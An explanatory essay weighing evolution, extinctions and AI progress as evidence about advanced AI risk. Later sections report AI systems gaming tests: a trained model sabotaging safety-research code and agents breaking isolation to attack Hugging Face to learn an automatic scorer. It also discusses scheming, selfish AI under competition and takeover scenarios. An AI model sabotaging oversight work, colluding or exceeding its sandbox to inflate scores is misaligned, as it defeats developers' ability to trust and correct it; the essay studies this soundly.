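The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not favour either the easy or the hard type of planet, because every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that intelligence evolved there. This is true of all 500 million civilisations if the planets are easy, and of all 1,000 if they are hard. Our evidence would be different if we had chosen Earth at random. A probe that visited a random planet and found intelligent life would favour the easy type by 500,000 to 1.

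This is the observation selection effect. It matters here because we are choosing between two rival theories about how evolution works everywhere, and only one is true. It would not matter if we knew that the universe contained equal numbers of planets where intelligence evolves easily and planets where it rarely evolves, because nearly all observers would then live on the easy planets and we could assume that we did too.

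The table adds a third observation, again with invented chances.

| Observation | Chance if easy | Chance if hard | Support for easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random planet has intelligent life | 1 in 2 | 1 in a million | 500,000 to 1 |
| Observers find that intelligence evolved on their own planet | certain | certain | none |
| Observers find clever animals on a distant branch of their own tree of life | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 |

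Philosophers disagree about the second row. The table follows the Self-Sampling Assumption, which holds that you should reason as if you were a random one of the observers who actually exist. A rival principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, adds that your existence favours theories that imply more observers like you. It would give the easy type a 500,000 to 1 advantage before considering any fossil evidence.

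Shulman and Bostrom's hard case is far more extreme, with intelligence evolving on one planet in 10^1000. They calculate that someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption should remain almost certain that intelligence evolves more easily than this, even if all other evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one. Under the same principle, anyone who gives even the slightest probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are. The dispute is unsettled, but a principle that can override almost any evidence seems a poor basis for a forecast about AI.

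### Clever animals on other branches

Observers are bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors but not in crows, so cognition that evolved separately is much better evidence than our own. With the invented chances in the table, someone who started at even odds would become 89 per cent confident in the easy type.

The octopus is the example most distantly related to us. Our last common ancestor lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools and communicate by sight. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be as intelligent as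 the great apes. The apes are weaker evidence that intelligence evolved separately, since our common ancestor with chimpanzees lived only about 6 million years ago and apes may have inherited much of their intelligence from shared ancestors.

These cases make it unlikely that evolving a crow's brain from a simple nervous system was extremely hard. They are weaker evidence about the steps before and after that. Nervous systems evolved only once, according to Shulman and Bostrom, so all these animals could have inherited the result of the same extraordinary luck. Similarly, eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, but all use light-sensitive proteins already present in a common ancestor.

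No other evolutionary branch has reached human-level intelligence. That may be because the final steps are hard, or because the first species to complete them takes over the niche and drives out its rivals, as humans may have done to the Neanderthals. Octopus or crow brains may also work in a way that could never develop into something like ours, just as chess programs beat every human player using methods that do not extend to other kinds of thinking.

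Shulman gives three readings in the slides for a talk. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from simple nervous systems, the last stretch from crow or chimpanzee to human may be hard, or the common ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend. We can't tell from the animals which is right. If all the difficulty lies between crows and humans, clever crows should be equally common on both types of planet, and the 8 to 1 ratio in the table becomes 1 to 1.

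### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. Intelligent observers appeared when the Earth was almost 5 billion years old, about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion. If intelligence usually took much less time than a star lasts, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it took about the same time, two unrelated processes would happen to match, which Carter thought an unlikely coincidence. The remaining possibility is that it usually takes far longer, in which case most planets never produce observers, and the few that do tend to produce them late.

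He proposed that the path to intelligence included one or more hard steps. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines such a step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". If there are n of them and they must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed before their habitable period T runs out, it follows that

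share that have succeeded by time t = (t / T)^n

average time left over = T / (n + 1)

With Carter's original figures, half of the Earth's habitable period remained when humans appeared, which suggests one hard step. More recent estimates give the Earth only about another billion years of habitability out of 5.6 billion, which suggests four or five. Many more than that is unlikely, because humans appeared when about 80 per cent of the period had passed. With seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of the planets where intelligence evolves would produce it that early, and with twenty, about 1 per cent would.

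We cannot tell how hard each step in the evolution of human intelligence was by looking at its date. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with people who try to pick five locks within an hour, where we hear only about those who succeed. When they succeed, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will both have taken about 15 to 20 minutes, because all five had to be opened within the hour.

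The most useful result for AI is about recent evolution. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart on average, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'. That counts against a long series of improbable changes in the human brain, but still allows the single one Carter had suggested, "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

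### An alternative without hard steps

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question whether any hard steps exist. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spaced fairly evenly, as Carter's model predicts, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years.

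But an event can look unique without being improbable. The first species to fill a niche may prevent others from evolving into it, or earlier examples may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. For instance, complex cells have acquired photosynthetic structures by absorbing bacteria at least twice. Biologists long knew of only one case, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done it separately about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known species, whereas land plants have over 500,000. If a similarly small lineage had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about it.

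Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to the slow rise of oxygen in the air. Permanent human settlement requires at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present oxygen level, and open fires need about 88 per cent. The air did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, so the Earth has been suitable for an industrial species for only the last 9 per cent of its history. This undermines Carter's reason for rejecting the first possibility, because intelligence could evolve quickly once conditions allow it.

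The team does not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and oxygen explains only part of the delay. Animals had enough oxygen for some 400 million years before any of them made fire, so the last step may still have been slow or lucky.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the genetic code and symbolic language were inherently hard steps. In both, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two have to develop together, and a small disturbance can undo the process. They support this conjecture with a mathematical model but offer no new evidence about how often either step succeeds.

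These accounts have different implications for AI. A delay caused by oxygen is irrelevant to engineers because computers don't need oxygen. If language was the hard step, developers have largely avoided it too, since they train their systems on text that people have already written. An obstacle in the basic design of brains would be a more serious problem for developers, and the timing and the animal evidence are least decisive about whether there was one.

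### Evolution's computation as an upper estimate

The second version of Shulman and Bostrom's argument requires a computer powerful enough to repeat evolution's search. They estimated that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons at any time. At 1,000 arithmetic operations per second for each neuron, simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10^37 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. Computers were then improving tenfold about every 6.7 years, so closing the gap would have taken around 140 years. The published estimates ran from 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons had to be. Engineers could presumably search more efficiently than evolution, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25.

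In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a similar total in a forecast of when AI might transform the world. Open Philanthropy circulated her report as a draft and did not officially publish it. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, she assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. Her calculation was

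10^16 seconds × 10^25 operations per second = 10^41 operations

She meant this as an upper estimate of the computation needed to train such a system, and gave it a weight of only 10 per cent. Another estimate, based on the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, came to about 10^28 after adjustments. Combining all her estimates with trends in computing gave a median date of 2052.

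The evolutionary figure is extremely rough. Shulman and Bostrom's inputs for simple neurons imply a total about 3,000 times larger. The figure may not be an upper limit either. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that evolution also had a whole physical environment to test animals in, and that simulating one could multiply the figure by many powers of ten. The observation selection effect raises the figure further if intelligence is hard to evolve. If it evolved on only one planet in a million, a faithful rerun would have to include the failures as well, and 10^41 would become 10^47.

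### What AI progress has added

Progress has been much faster than Cotra assumed. The blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares her forecast with later events. Effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. Most of the error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress. Putting the measured growth into a later version of the model moves the predicted date to about 2030.

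The evolutionary estimate had little to do with this. Alexander finds that removing every estimate except the one based on the human brain, with tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the forecast. (He gives the evolutionary total as 10^45, which does not match Cotra's own multiplication.)

The largest system of 2020, GPT-3, took about 10^23 operations to train. Six years of growth at 10.7 times a year would bring that to roughly 10^29 in 2020 terms, about a trillionth of Cotra's evolutionary total. With roughly that much computation, AI systems have become useful across a wide range of work. By May 2026, METR, an organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, estimated that the leading model could complete tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours about half the time, though its tests are unreliable beyond that length. People still dispute whether any system has human-level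 general intelligence, but developers clearly did not need anything like evolution's computation to build systems this capable.

This is stronger evidence than anything in the fossil record about what engineers can do, but weaker evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. The systems learned from human writing, so they started with much of what evolution and culture had already produced. Success in building AI would therefore support the conclusion of Shulman and Bostrom's four-step argument without showing that the second step was right.

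### Comparison with the ice cores

The ice cores cover eight glacial cycles, but human-level intelligence has evolved only once in the one tree of life we know. Crows and octopuses are further examples of just part of that evolution.

Fossil skulls show that brains grew but, unlike the ice, reveal very little about the cause. Nobody can measure how strongly selection favoured intelligence over those 3 million years, or how many promising lineages failed. Climate researchers know the total forcing in the last ice age to within about 25%. The corresponding quantity for intelligence would be the amount of search that evolution needed, and Shulman and Bostrom's range for the computing power alone covers 13 powers of ten.

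Telescopes might find more instances. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets if there are no hard steps, and rare if photosynthesis or the origin of life is one. Oxygen on many such planets would be the first evidence on this question from outside our tree of life. But it would be evidence only about the early steps, which AI developers can skip, and not about how hard it is for a simple nervous system to evolve into a human brain.

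## The gap between natural selection and human goals as evidence about trained AI

Natural selection spreads genes that help their carriers, or their carriers' relatives, leave more surviving offspring than others do. This process produced the human brain, yet hardly anyone sets out to multiply copies of their own genes, and many people use contraception to have sex without having children. Some researchers see this as a warning to AI developers that a system could do well throughout training and still end up with goals other than those it was trained to pursue.

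Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved, but they need not find a gap between their own goals and what natural selection favours. Beings who cared only about spreading their genes could have studied their past as easily as we can, and they would have found no gap. The gap we find is therefore evidence, but its relevance to AI depends on how closely training resembles natural selection.

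### From an illustration to a forecast

Developers train most AI systems by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its score on a training objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call this process the base optimiser. It may sometimes produce a model that searches through plans for the ones that best serve some goal. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser, and the problem of making its goal match the training objective "inner alignment". "Outer alignment" is the separate problem of choosing an objective that captures what the developers want.

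In one example, an AI learns to find the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so reaching the door and reaching something red earn the same score. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the AI may navigate competently to a red object instead of the door.

Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an illustration, with natural selection as the base optimiser and the human brain as the mesa-optimiser. They offer it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Most living things, such as plants, do not pursue goals and only respond in ways that selection has favoured, so the comparison applies to an AI only if training gives it goals of its own.

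Three years later, *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the comparison to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI becomes good at things far outside its training, such as physics or bioengineering, while the good behaviour its developers trained into it fails to carry over. Human abilities extended far beyond the conditions in which they evolved. People reached the Moon, for example, without generations of selection among rocket engineers. But they did not come to care about genetic fitness as their abilities grew. Our ape ancestors could not have reasoned about fitness and ate because they were hungry, and people still eat because food tastes good, even though they can reason about fitness.

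Soares also gives a reason for concern that would hold even if the comparison with evolution failed completely. Very different tasks all reward accurate beliefs and sound planning, so many kinds of training push a system towards the same general skills. Nothing pushes its goals towards ours with similar force, because a good planner can plan for almost any end. This is a theoretical argument, and no past record supports it directly.

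Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, used the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". One of their examples is that people evolved a taste for sugar, which provides energy, and then invented sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost none. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the book also says that nobody can predict a person's behaviour by reading their DNA, and that engineers know even less about how a model's weights produce its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the link between what developers train for and what an AI ends up wanting will be complicated, and perhaps impossible to predict.

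The claim became much stronger over those six years, although nobody had learned anything new about human evolution that would support the change. In 2019, the claim was that a mismatch can happen, and one case is enough to prove that. By 2025, it was that developers should expect a mismatch by default. Supporting that claim requires some reason to think AI training shares whatever caused the mismatch in people.

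### Matching the parts

Soares and Yudkowsky compare AI training to natural selection. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks training is more like the learning a brain does during one lifetime. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023) sets out his comparison level by level. The table shows both comparisons.

| In humans | If training is like natural selection | If training is like lifetime learning |
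|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | The developers' search for good training methods |
| Genome | The weights, roughly | The training code |
| Brain connections that form through experience | What the model works out while in use | The weights |
| Hunger, pleasure and pain | The goals the model ends up with | The rewards that developers set |
| A person's experiences | Situations the model meets after training | The training data |

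Neither version has a good counterpart to the developers. Natural selection has no foresight, so it could not have adjusted our taste for sugar in anticipation of sucralose. Developers can test a model in unusual situations, examine its internal activity, change the reward and train it again. Parents also correct children, but they cannot look inside a child's brain or restore it to an earlier state. Soares concedes that people have a better chance than natural selection did because they can foresee such problems, but he thought none of the methods available in 2022 looked hopeful.

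### Two learners or one

Pope's main objection is that natural selection shaped a learning process, whereas gradient descent shapes the learner itself. Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies. Selection changes only the genes that configure the next learner, which has to start again.

A modern person who uses contraception is therefore a new learner with much the same genes as an ancient person but different experiences growing up, rather than an ancient person whose behaviour changed in new surroundings. Comparing the two is like training the same kind of AI system twice on different data and finding that the results differ. The warning is about a single trained system that changes its behaviour once it leaves training, which would be much more surprising.

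Yudkowsky uses ice cream to make the same point as the sucralose example. Pope's simpler explanation is that eating ice cream is rewarding, and learners tend to repeat what has rewarded them. Natural selection could not discourage eating a food that did not exist yet, but developers who dislike something a model does can stop rewarding it. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness for rewards to reinforce, whereas a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value, so it already has the relevant concepts.

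Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) extends the objection to the sudden growth of human abilities. If a brain makes two small updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in the time natural selection takes to make one. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost at death. If people pass on even a ten-thousandth of it, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. This assumes that one update in a brain is worth one generation of selection, which nobody can check, but the estimate of 100,000 could be a hundred times too high and still explain a sudden jump.

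AI developers have no such wasted learning to recover, because they already use most of their computation to train one large model and comparatively little to search for better learning methods. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers should still worry about their fuel tanks exploding, but they can learn almost nothing about that risk from this company.

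Pope seems to be right about the mechanism, and this considerably weakens the human case as a way to estimate how often training goes wrong, but the underlying worry remains. His version replaces hunger and pleasure with rewards that developers choose, and those rewards are stand-ins too. Developers can't reward honesty directly, so they reward answers that a person or a program judges to be honest, and a model can also earn that reward by being persuasive. Pope considers it uninteresting that a learner tends to do more of what earned it a reward, but this tendency is reassuring only if the reward matches what the developers want in all the cases that matter.

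### Replies to Pope

Pope says we should stop citing evolution, even as an illustration, once we understand why human abilities and goals developed as they did and see that the cause is missing from AI development. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* replies that this standard would also rule out most other arguments from reference classes, since one can nearly always find some difference in mechanism.

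Climate research suggests a middle position. Sherwood and colleagues kept the ice age as evidence and corrected for its different feedbacks, but nobody has proposed a comparable correction for the difference between selecting genomes and adjusting weights. Without one, the human case might justify a large change in someone's estimate of the risk or almost none. The disagreement between Pope and his critics is mostly about how large that change should be.

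Another reply compares natural selection to the programmers rather than to gradient descent, because programmers try out many designs and keep the ones that work. One objection is that programmers' reasons for choosing their methods have very little in common with the causes of evolution. That is true, but it also makes the reply somewhat less reassuring, because commercial pressure could lead programmers to keep a design for reasons unrelated to its safety.

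*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a long review of the debate from January 2025, traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how much AI systems will do without supervision. This seems to be the central disagreement. Pope's version fits well while developers control everything a system learns from. A system that kept learning by itself for months, from data it had chosen, would be more like an adult human, with drives that were fixed earlier and nobody in a position to retrain it. Pope expects that AIs that seek out their own training data could improve quickly, but he thinks developers will be able to study the process on a small scale first. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic, although its revised analogy gives grounds for both reassurance and concern.

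A mismatch in goals would not necessarily be dangerous, either. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He aims for enough control over an AI's motives and options to use its work safely. By that standard, a system with somewhat strange goals might be acceptable if it had no interest in taking control and few opportunities to do so. Human evolution provides little evidence about this, because nobody was guiding that process to make safe use of people's work.

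### Whether people are a failure by evolution's standard

There are more than 8 billion people, which would be surprising if humans had become badly misaligned with natural selection. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are one of natural selection's great successes, with a population more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. It suggests that if misaligned minds usually ended in disaster for the process that made them, archaeologists might have found the ruins of earlier species whose intelligence led them to stop reproducing.

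Commenters on the essay object that it measures the wrong thing. Natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the total. For example, a gene might help everyone in a group but leave its own carriers with fewer children than their neighbours. If the group grows from 1,000 to 5,000 people and the carriers from 500 to 1,000, the number of copies of the gene doubles, but its share falls from 50 to 20 per cent. Once the group fills its habitat and stops growing, the gene will probably disappear. Judged by share, a healthy adult who could raise four children and chooses to have none is doing badly, however many other people there are.

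The commenters explain more accurately how selection works. The essay replies that the choice of measure hardly matters, because the feared outcome with AI is human extinction, and humans score far above zero on any sensible measure of evolutionary success. The two sides are answering different questions. People's goals do differ from the standard that shaped them, as the share of genes shows, but the size of the population shows that this difference has not been disastrous so far.

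"So far" covers a short time, since cheap and reliable contraception has been common for only two or three generations, though people have had some forms of it for thousands of years. One commenter expects selection to correct the mismatch eventually, as people who strongly want children leave more descendants. Another replies that societies may change too quickly for that. The lack of ruined cities is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if such failures usually ended a lineage's chance of producing observers, we would not be here to record one in our own. The essay acknowledges this selection effect.

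Natural selection also may not have had a single standard, since it favours whatever traits work at the time. Dark peppered moths spread when soot blackened English woods, and pale ones recovered when the air became cleaner. In people, selection favoured a desire for sex, a wish for children and a readiness to look after them, and most people still have all three. Family size has also long varied with circumstances. Foragers, for whom young children are a burden, generally have fewer than farmers, for whom they are useful labour. On this view, people have kept many of the goals that selection gave them, and an AI whose developers held their standard constant might keep the goals that training gave it even more reliably. Sucralose is harder to fit into this account, because it satisfies the evolved taste for sweetness without supplying the calories that made the taste useful.

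### Competition as a source of selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, makes a different argument from evolution in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The argument about contraception concerns a mind that fails to adopt the standard that shaped it, whereas Hendrycks worries that selection will shape AI systems too effectively. He argues that companies and armed forces will compete, that the AI systems that gain the most influence will spread, and that over time this will favour systems that deceive, acquire power and protect themselves.

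The two arguments are compatible. Natural selection produced animals that defend themselves and their young, and this did not require any of them to care about genes. But evidence for one argument is not evidence for the other. Hendrycks's argument depends more on who decides which systems get copied than on how gradient descent works.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think the comparison between natural selection and AI development is flawed. *The Selfish Machine?* accepts that AI development meets the minimum conditions for natural selection, since systems vary, new versions inherit features from old ones, and some spread more than others. But many different processes meet these conditions. A forum version of the argument, *The Selfish Machine*, gives computer viruses as a marginal example, because the most infectious ones spread but they often do not mutate by themselves.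 The more that intelligent planners direct the process, the less it resembles selection in the wild.

They compare AI development to domestication. Farmers chose which animals would breed and often preferred docile ones, and AI companies can likewise keep the systems that behave as customers want. Even ruthless competition between companies does not necessarily favour selfish machines if obedient ones sell better. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, similarly proposes that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding than natural selection.

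Domestication is a useful comparison because we can see the results of many cases in which people bred animals for a purpose. Those results are only partly reassuring. Breeders have generally obtained the traits they selected for, but they have also produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe, and some people bred dogs to fight. Breeders could also select only for traits they could observe. An AI that understood how its developers were judging it might behave well for that reason, which a dog cannot do.

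Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the outcome could be extremely dangerous if very capable AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision and compete for resources. In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have since made a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. They warn that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence, just as viruses and bacteria are dangerous without it.

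Boudry replied to them in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He welcomes their attention to evolution, which he thinks most writers on AI risk neglect, but considers the feral scenario more remote than they suggest. He also grants that selection is hard to reverse once it escapes control. Smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated. Past evolution supports this conditional claim fairly well, since uncontrolled replicators have repeatedly become harder to get rid of. It is not enough to establish whether AI systems will escape their breeders, because that depends on computer security and companies' decisions.

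### What trained models have done

Researchers can now test directly whether training can produce goals that developers did not intend, instead of relying on evidence from apes and dogs. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on cheating by a language model. They gave the model documents that described ways to pass coding tests without solving the problem. They then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked, and it learned to cheat, as expected.

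Around the same time, the model also began to misbehave in ways that its training had never rewarded. For example, it cooperated with people who had harmful aims. When the team asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time.

The team then repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not develop. Although the rewards were the same, the model learned something different, apparently because it no longer connected cheating with being a bad actor. Natural selection has no obvious counterpart, since what anyone says about a gene does not affect whether it spreads. The result gives some support to both sides of the earlier debate, because training produced goals or habits that nobody had asked for, but developers found the cause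 and largely prevented the wider misbehaviour.

A sceptic can fairly object that the team taught the model about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, however, happened during a test of AI agents' computer-security skills, not a test of whether they would misbehave. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, found that about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

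Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could get a passing score anyway. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

This looks almost like the reverse of contraception, where people largely ignore the standard that shaped them. These agents pursued a passing score so hard that they neglected what the test was for. In Hubinger's terms, this resembles a failure of outer alignment, the gap between a score and the developers' intentions, more than one of inner alignment. But Hubinger and colleagues also warn that a system's behaviour does not show which goal, if any, it is using internally. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which does not fit a simple desire to raise their own scores.

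The team spent only six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the analysis to AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, so the report is better evidence of what the agents did than of which part of their training led them to do it.

### Why this is not an outside record

The experiment and the incident both involve AI systems built with current methods, the same kind of system that the claim about advanced AI concerns. They are therefore more relevant than human evolution, and using them as evidence doesn't require deciding whether a genome corresponds to weights or to training code. Researchers can also change one condition and run the training again, which they can't do with the last 3 million years of human evolution.

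But they have the same limits as the thermometer record. The Hugging Face attack, though unplanned, happened inside a test that OpenAI had designed, so it does not count as an earlier natural instance. People could also study and shut down all the systems involved, whereas the sharp left turn concerns systems that people might no longer be able to correct.

Soares wrote in 2022 that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, and that people already had most of the advance warning he expected. Present-day tests can therefore do little to change his mind in either direction. A climate model that fits the thermometer record can still fail badly under ice-age conditions, as CESM2 did. Human evolution is the closest equivalent to that test for claims about trained minds, but natural selection acted on a different kind of learner, whereas the ice age happened on the same planet that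 climate models simulate today.

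## Displaced species and past catastrophes as a record for AI risk

Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends largely on what people decide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses their situation to argue that the fate of humans could depend in the same way on machines more intelligent than us. His argument relies on the more general claim that a more capable species tends to displace others. Researchers have dated the bones of many extinct animals and the earliest traces of people on each continent, so they can check whether extinctions followed human arrival. Of the records people have compared with advanced AI, this one is the most like a climate record.

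### Large animals after people arrived

Most of the world's largest land animals died out within the last 50,000 years. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. Giant ground sloths, many relatives of the elephant, and predators such as sabre-toothed cats disappeared. Small mammals, plants and insects lost very few species. No other extinction in the past 66 million years was so heavily biased towards large animals.

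Africa and southern Asia lost the smallest share of their large species. Northern Eurasia lost more, the Americas lost more still, and Australia and its neighbouring islands lost nearly all of theirs. African animals had evolved alongside humans, which may have given them some defences. The first people Australian animals met were already skilled hunters.

Svenning and colleagues find strong support for human pressure as a major cause of the extinctions and little support for climate, the main rival explanation. The last ice age ended during this period and habitats changed quickly, but earlier ice ages had ended without comparable losses. The extinctions also happened at very different times in different places, and they affected every kind of habitat from the Arctic to the tropics. New Zealand's moas, giant flightless birds, outlived the last ice age by thousands of years and disappeared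 after people arrived about 700 years ago.

Other researchers still disagree. *Destructive by nature?*, an essay on the same extinctions, cites two recent modelling studies that reached opposite conclusions, one that the climate caused them and the other that humans did. Few archaeological sites contain the remains of these animals, so there is little direct evidence of hunting.

The dates are less decisive than they look, partly because few extinctions have been dated directly. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* makes this point. The oldest known camp is probably younger than the first arrival, and the youngest known bone is probably older than the last animal. Suppose people reached a region 14,000 years ago and a species died out there 13,000 years ago. If the oldest known camp is 13,400 years old and the youngest known bone is 13,600, the species will seem to have vanished 200 years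 before people arrived. Errors in dating air trapped in ice can also reverse the apparent order of warming and rising carbon dioxide.

Researchers can use the genomes of living animals to reconstruct how a species' population rose and fell, without having to find its most recent fossils. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* links the declines to the spread of modern humans rather than to climate. If climate had controlled population sizes, they should have followed the glacial cycles. This evidence comes only from species that survived, so it cannot show directly why other species went extinct.

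In 2006 the palaeontologists Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky thought that a mass extinction would have been very unlikely without people, but that climate change affected its timing and perhaps its size. Evidence since then has mostly strengthened the case that people caused the extinctions. The remaining dispute matters fairly little to the argument about AI. If half of all large species died out and people caused three-quarters of those losses, then people wiped out 37.5 per cent of large species rather than 50 per cent, a small change compared with others that the argument requires.

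How people drove other species extinct may matter more. Most predators do not exterminate their prey, because the prey evolve defences and because predators starve when prey become scarce. Human hunters, however, could live on other food while they killed the last animals of a slow-breeding species. An AI system would not need to hunt people, but it might similarly take land or energy they need without depending on them to survive. Whether it would do so depends on its goals and on how much control people keep over it, and fossils contain no evidence about either.

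### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals were much more like us than mammoths were, so their disappearance looks like a better comparison. They had lived in Eurasia for about 400,000 years when they vanished around 40,000 years ago, roughly when modern humans were spreading through their territory.

Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 researchers to rate possible causes of Neanderthal extinction on a scale from 0 to 6. Demographic causes, such as small populations and inbreeding, averaged 3.41, environmental causes 3.08, and competition with modern humans 2.40. The highest-rated single factor was small population size, at 4.44. A cognitive advantage of modern humans, the factor most relevant to AI, averaged 2.19. Of the 11 specific factors, only differences in body form scored lower.

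The survey measures opinion, and respondents were deeply divided on both competition and the environment. Only 29 per cent of the experts the team emailed responded. The categories also overlap in practice, because a small population might have lasted many thousands of years longer if nobody else had arrived.

Two studies of climate have results that don't fit well with climate as the only cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates that the area with a suitable climate had shrunk by the time they disappeared, but that it had been about as small at least twice before, around 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and they had survived. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* finds instead that suitable territory stayed the same or grew while the population fell. It also says that nobody has substantiated claims of direct fighting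 between Neanderthals and modern humans, though the presence of modern humans could have kept Neanderthals out of the best places.

The ecological principle of competitive exclusion holds that two species with identical needs cannot share a habitat indefinitely. Real competitors rarely have identical needs. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* argues that how long the two species could coexist depended on how many plant-eating animals there were to hunt. So even in the case of Neanderthals and Homo sapiens, the principle does not predict that the more capable species must win.

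Extinction may not be quite the right word for what happened to the Neanderthals, either. They had children with modern humans, and many people carry some of their DNA today. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* examines whether repeated small migrations could have absorbed them into the larger population. Such absorption has no obvious equivalent in AI.

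### Turning extinctions into probabilities

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) is an attempt to turn records like these into a starting probability that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cause human extinction by 2070. It averages estimates of how often disaster occurred in several reference classes. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and expects readers to adjust the numbers using other arguments.

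The most heavily weighted class is the arrival of a newly capable species. Humans are the obvious member, but Freitas-Groff also considers the other great apes and the other primates, which are also intelligent but are not known to have exterminated anything. Dividing the human figure by the number of species in each group gives that group's average.

| Animals affected | Share lost to humans | Average over 8 great apes | Average over 450 primates |
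|---|---|---|---|
| Large animal species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected for the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The first column of percentages shows how much the answer depends on which victims one counts. The other two columns depend on which species one considers similar to AI, and this choice changes the answer by a factor of 450.

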